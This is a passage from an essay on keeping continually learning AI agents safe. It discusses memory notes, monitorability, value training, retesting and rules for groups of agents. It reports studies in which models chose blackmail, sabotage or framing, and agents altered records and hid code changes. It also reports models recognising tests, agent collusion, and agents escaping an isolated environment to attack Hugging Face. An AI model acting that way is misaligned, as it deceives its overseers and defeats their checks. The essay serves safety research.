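DeepMind's plan assumes that developers will keep building leading AI systems in the current way for the foreseeable future. Shah and colleagues defend this assumption for about five years, to 2030. They expect more computation, more data and better algorithms to keep producing gains, and they think any rival approach would start far behind in expertise and money. If progress under the current approach stalled, the plan would matter less because the danger would be smaller. If a different approach replaced it, many of the plan's methods would no longer be appropriate, and DeepMind would have to "fundamentally reconsider" the plan.

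The paper's definition of the current approach includes search, tools and scaffolds as well as learning, so it covers an agent with a growing file of notes. A shift towards knowledge outside the weights therefore might not count as a different approach. But the paper's plan excludes "goal drift", in which reasoning at run time changes a model's concepts so much that its goals change too. The paper acknowledges that learning from the input could in principle invalidate any safety that came from training.

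Shah and colleagues chose to wait because models were still poor at learning new things from their input, and because their design seemed to limit how much sequential reasoning they could do, however much text they could take in. Byrnes later made a similar argument about fixed weights. The first reason is weaker now that a system whose weights were probably fixed has found a new inequality in three days, though finding an inequality is very different from rethinking its own goals.

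The plan does cover a model that seems to pursue a different goal because it is in an unfamiliar situation. Most changes researchers have measured in agents with memory look more like this than like new goals, so the plan may apply to more of today's problem than its exclusion of goal drift suggests. The plan also assumes that ability will grow without large jumps, so that developers can see new risks coming. That assumption would hold if useful notes built up slowly, but not if there were a sudden sharp left turn.

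### Keeping what agents learn in readable text

One proposal is to have agents record what they learn in written notes that people can read. Developers can then review each note before other agents use it, keep dated versions, and delete any note that causes trouble. They can't do any of this reliably with a fact stored across billions of weights.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for preserving this kind of openness in a model's reasoning. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A transformer can send a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it as a token and reading it back, so long chains of reasoning must pass through text. Because models learned from human writing, they mostly use that text as people would, and they have often written things like "Let's hack" before misbehaving.

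The argument is stronger for memory than for reasoning. A model can work out a short plan inside its layers without writing anything down. But if its weights are fixed and its input starts empty, it can remember the plan next week only if something outside the model has stored it.

Dated versions also make faults easier to trace. Suppose an agent's notes have gone through 4,096 versions, and the agent now grants refunds it shouldn't. The developer can repeat a request for such a refund with version 2,048 to see whether the fault was already there. Each test halves the range of versions where the fault could have begun, so 12 tests find the version that introduced it. This works only if the fault persisted once it appeared and the agent behaves consistently enough to test.

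The most obvious limit on human review is volume. OpenAI's agents wrote perhaps a billion tokens in 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 25 working years to read that. If the agents had kept only 1% of it as notes, reading those would still take three months. Other AI systems can do most of the reading, but then safety depends on their judgement.

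A careful reviewer may also find nothing wrong with memories that make an agent less safe. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, memories of entirely harmless tasks made agents carry out more harmful requests. Reading notes is a good way to find a bad lesson, such as the customer service agent's belief that refunds please customers, but a poor way to predict the combined effect of thousands of harmless notes.

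Notes may also stop being readable. Korbak and colleagues warn that reasoning could drift from clear English as developers do more reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results. Rewarding short reasoning could make a model leave out important steps, and penalising thoughts that look bad could make its written reasoning a less faithful record of how it decides. The same pressures would apply to notes. Private shorthand takes fewer tokens to read, and rewarding notes for helping the next session does not reward clarity.

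Developers could at least measure the drift. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a capable language model to grade reasoning on legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). A similar check on an agent's notes could test whether a reader who has only the notes can predict what the agent will do with them.

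The larger threat is memory stored as lists of numbers instead of text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers, like those a model uses internally, takes up 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. The model couldn't use all of that capacity, but even a small part of it would give developers a reason to store memories this way. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may have to train another model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. They would then need to know that the translation was honest, the same problem ARC had with its reporter.

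Today's widely used agents already keep their notes as text, so developers sacrifice little for now by keeping memory readable. They will sacrifice more if unreadable memory turns out to work much better.

### Teaching reasons as well as rules

Reviewing a model's notes doesn't change how the model responds to what it learns. Christiano hopes that an aligned model will try to stay aligned, but this requires values that still apply when the model finds options its developers never considered. Anthropic and OpenAI both now say they want to train such values by explaining the reasons behind their rules.

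In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, since rules can't anticipate every situation. They also think that a narrow rule can teach a model something unintended about itself. If Claude always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. Anthropic says that its previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, but that it now believes models need to understand why it wants them to act in certain ways.

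A model that follows a rule because of the reasons behind it may drop the rule when it meets a better argument, or one that only seems better. Debating another model changed many of GPT-5's stated answers. The constitution therefore treats human oversight differently from most other matters. It says Claude should not undermine legitimate oversight even when Claude is confident that its own reasoning justifies doing so, and that this disposition must withstand flaws in Claude's other values. If it did, people could still correct a model whose other values had changed. But this approach depends heavily on one disposition surviving everything the model learns.

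OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new structure is built around five values and is meant to explain why the model should act as it does. A new section covers how to use memory in proportion to the task while respecting the user's privacy and control.

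According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI's spec still consists mostly of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's document emphasises character. OpenAI's spec tells the model to help people reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This matters for a system that keeps learning, because such a system might become confident that it knows what people would want if they understood as much as it does. The spec also tells the model to support correction and shutdown. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

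Both documents describe aims. OpenAI says its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Anthropic has published evidence that explaining reasons helps. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional situations where it could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different material and measured how often each copy did these things.

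| Training material | Amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

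The last row is the most encouraging evidence that values can carry over to new situations. In that training data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet training on it changed what the model did when it faced temptation itself. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

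Explanation may not account for all of the improvement, because the quality of the answers evidently mattered a great deal too. Before training on the advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, barely below the starting rate, even though the unrevised answers also came from a model instructed to follow the constitution.

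The experiments also tested fresh models, so they show that values can survive more training, but not whether they can survive a year of accumulated notes. Some results hinted that the values are fragile. Claude made harmful choices more often when the AI in the story had another name, and the trained models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe. If the values belong partly to a character the model has learned to play, a long memory that draws it away from that character might weaken them.

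Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. In later work using simulated workplaces, Anthropic still found agents altering records and hiding code changes.

### Testing the whole system again

If nobody can be sure that trained values will last, developers can keep checking them. Before release, they test a model with its original weights and an empty store, (W₀, E₀) in the notation of the freeze test. After the model has worked for a year, users depend on (W₀, E₁), where E₁ contains thousands of notes written since those tests.

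Byrnes doubts that any test before release can give high confidence about a system that keeps learning. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he says he has seen a huge amount of human behaviour and can observe his own mind directly, but is still deeply uncertain about what humanity will be like in the future. An AI that runs a company has to keep working out new things in new fields, and nobody can include those discoveries in a test in advance. He compares the possible change in its values to the way a person's values change over decades, rather than while answering one question.

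Testing again later avoids part of this problem, because the discoveries made so far are in the store. A developer can copy the agent with all its notes, test the copy and then delete it, so the tests leave no trace in the original's memory.

How often an agent is tested should depend on how much it has experienced. The customer service agent that Shao and colleagues tested went from behaving well to behaving badly in about ten conversations. A busy agent could have that many in a few minutes, so a monthly test might find the problem weeks late.

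Developers would also have to test many agents, since each one that keeps its own notes becomes a slightly different system. Suppose 1% of a company's agents have picked up a dangerous habit, and the developer tests m of them at random. The chance of missing every bad one is

0.99^m

If 1% of agents have learned an unwanted habit, testing 100 agents at random has a 37% chance of missing it, and testing 300 has a 5% chance, even if the test always detects the habit in an agent that has it. If the agents share one store of notes, fewer versions need testing, but one bad note can affect every agent.

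An experienced agent may also be harder to test. Korbak and colleagues note that models sometimes recognise a test, which can change how they behave. An agent with a year of records about its customers, its usual workload and how its colleagues write could notice that an invented case doesn't fit. Real requests replayed from its history would be more convincing, but they may contain few serious temptations to misbehave.

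Retraining an agent on the kind of case it failed can fix that failure without making the agent behave well elsewhere. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on situations similar to the blackmail test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail close to zero, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. The training had made the test mostly useless as a warning sign of other misbehavior, so developers need some tests that they never train on.

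Shah and colleagues recommend that developers broaden training by searching for inputs that make a model fail and by continuing to train it after release. They accept that it is unclear how to show that the training covers enough of what a model will encounter. Memory complicates this because a retrained model may respond differently to its old notes. Nobody has tested the new weights with those notes, so the developer has to repeat the tests before redeploying the agent.

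### Rules for groups of agents

Testing agents one at a time can miss abilities that exist only in a group. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "patchwork AGI" for the possibility that general ability might first appear when many limited agents with different skills work together, though none has it alone. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in DeepMind's main plan. If a dangerous ability came from combining easily copied parts, safeguards on one part wouldn't help, because someone could rebuild that part without them.

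Human societies manage a similar problem with contracts, courts, audits and professional reputations, which work tolerably well even among people with very different values. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think AI needs its own version of these institutions. They believe an intelligence explosion is already under way in groups of agents and in people's work with them, and ask whether we will build social infrastructure to match it.

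In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade with one another inside sandbox economies, which are closed or partly closed systems with market rules, auditable records, reputation tracking and outside oversight. The paper distinguishes these economies by whether people design them or they arise spontaneously, and by how freely they connect to the human economy. It suggests that riskier industries might first test agents in a closed economy, and treats a spontaneous, open one as the default if nobody intervenes.

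The collusion game that Han and colleagues ran, in which colluders gained 20% if they succeeded and lost 20% if they failed, shows what rules could do. Suppose an auditor catches each colluder with probability d and takes a share f of its starting capital. If collusion succeeds with probability s, it then pays on average only if

1.2s + 0.8(1 − s) − d × f > 1

Even when success is certain, penalties deter collusion once d × f, the chance of detection times the share of capital taken, reaches 0.2. An auditor who catches one colluder in four has to take 80% of its capital to deter it. If the auditor catches fewer than one in five, even taking all of it isn't enough. Penalties therefore depend on records that make misconduct visible, which is another reason to keep agents' notes and messages readable.

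The calculation also assumes that agents respond to incentives. In the same team's mathematics experiment, agents kept following a habit after it began to reduce their rewards. A fine might work on such agents only after they saw several others fined.

Human institutions also rely on people being different from one another. If five independent reviewers each miss a fault 20% of the time, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Five copies of the same model may miss the same faults, so the chance could stay close to 20%. Using models from different developers would help, though these models learn from much of the same text.

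Agents in a closed economy must also be kept from getting out. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were working in an environment that should have been isolated. Reputation also works only if agents can't easily escape a bad record, and an agent, unlike a person, can start again with an empty store and a new name. Attaching the record to the weights would punish every user of the same model for one agent's conduct. It would be more practical to attach it to the company that runs the agent, which would then have a reason to check what its agents write down.
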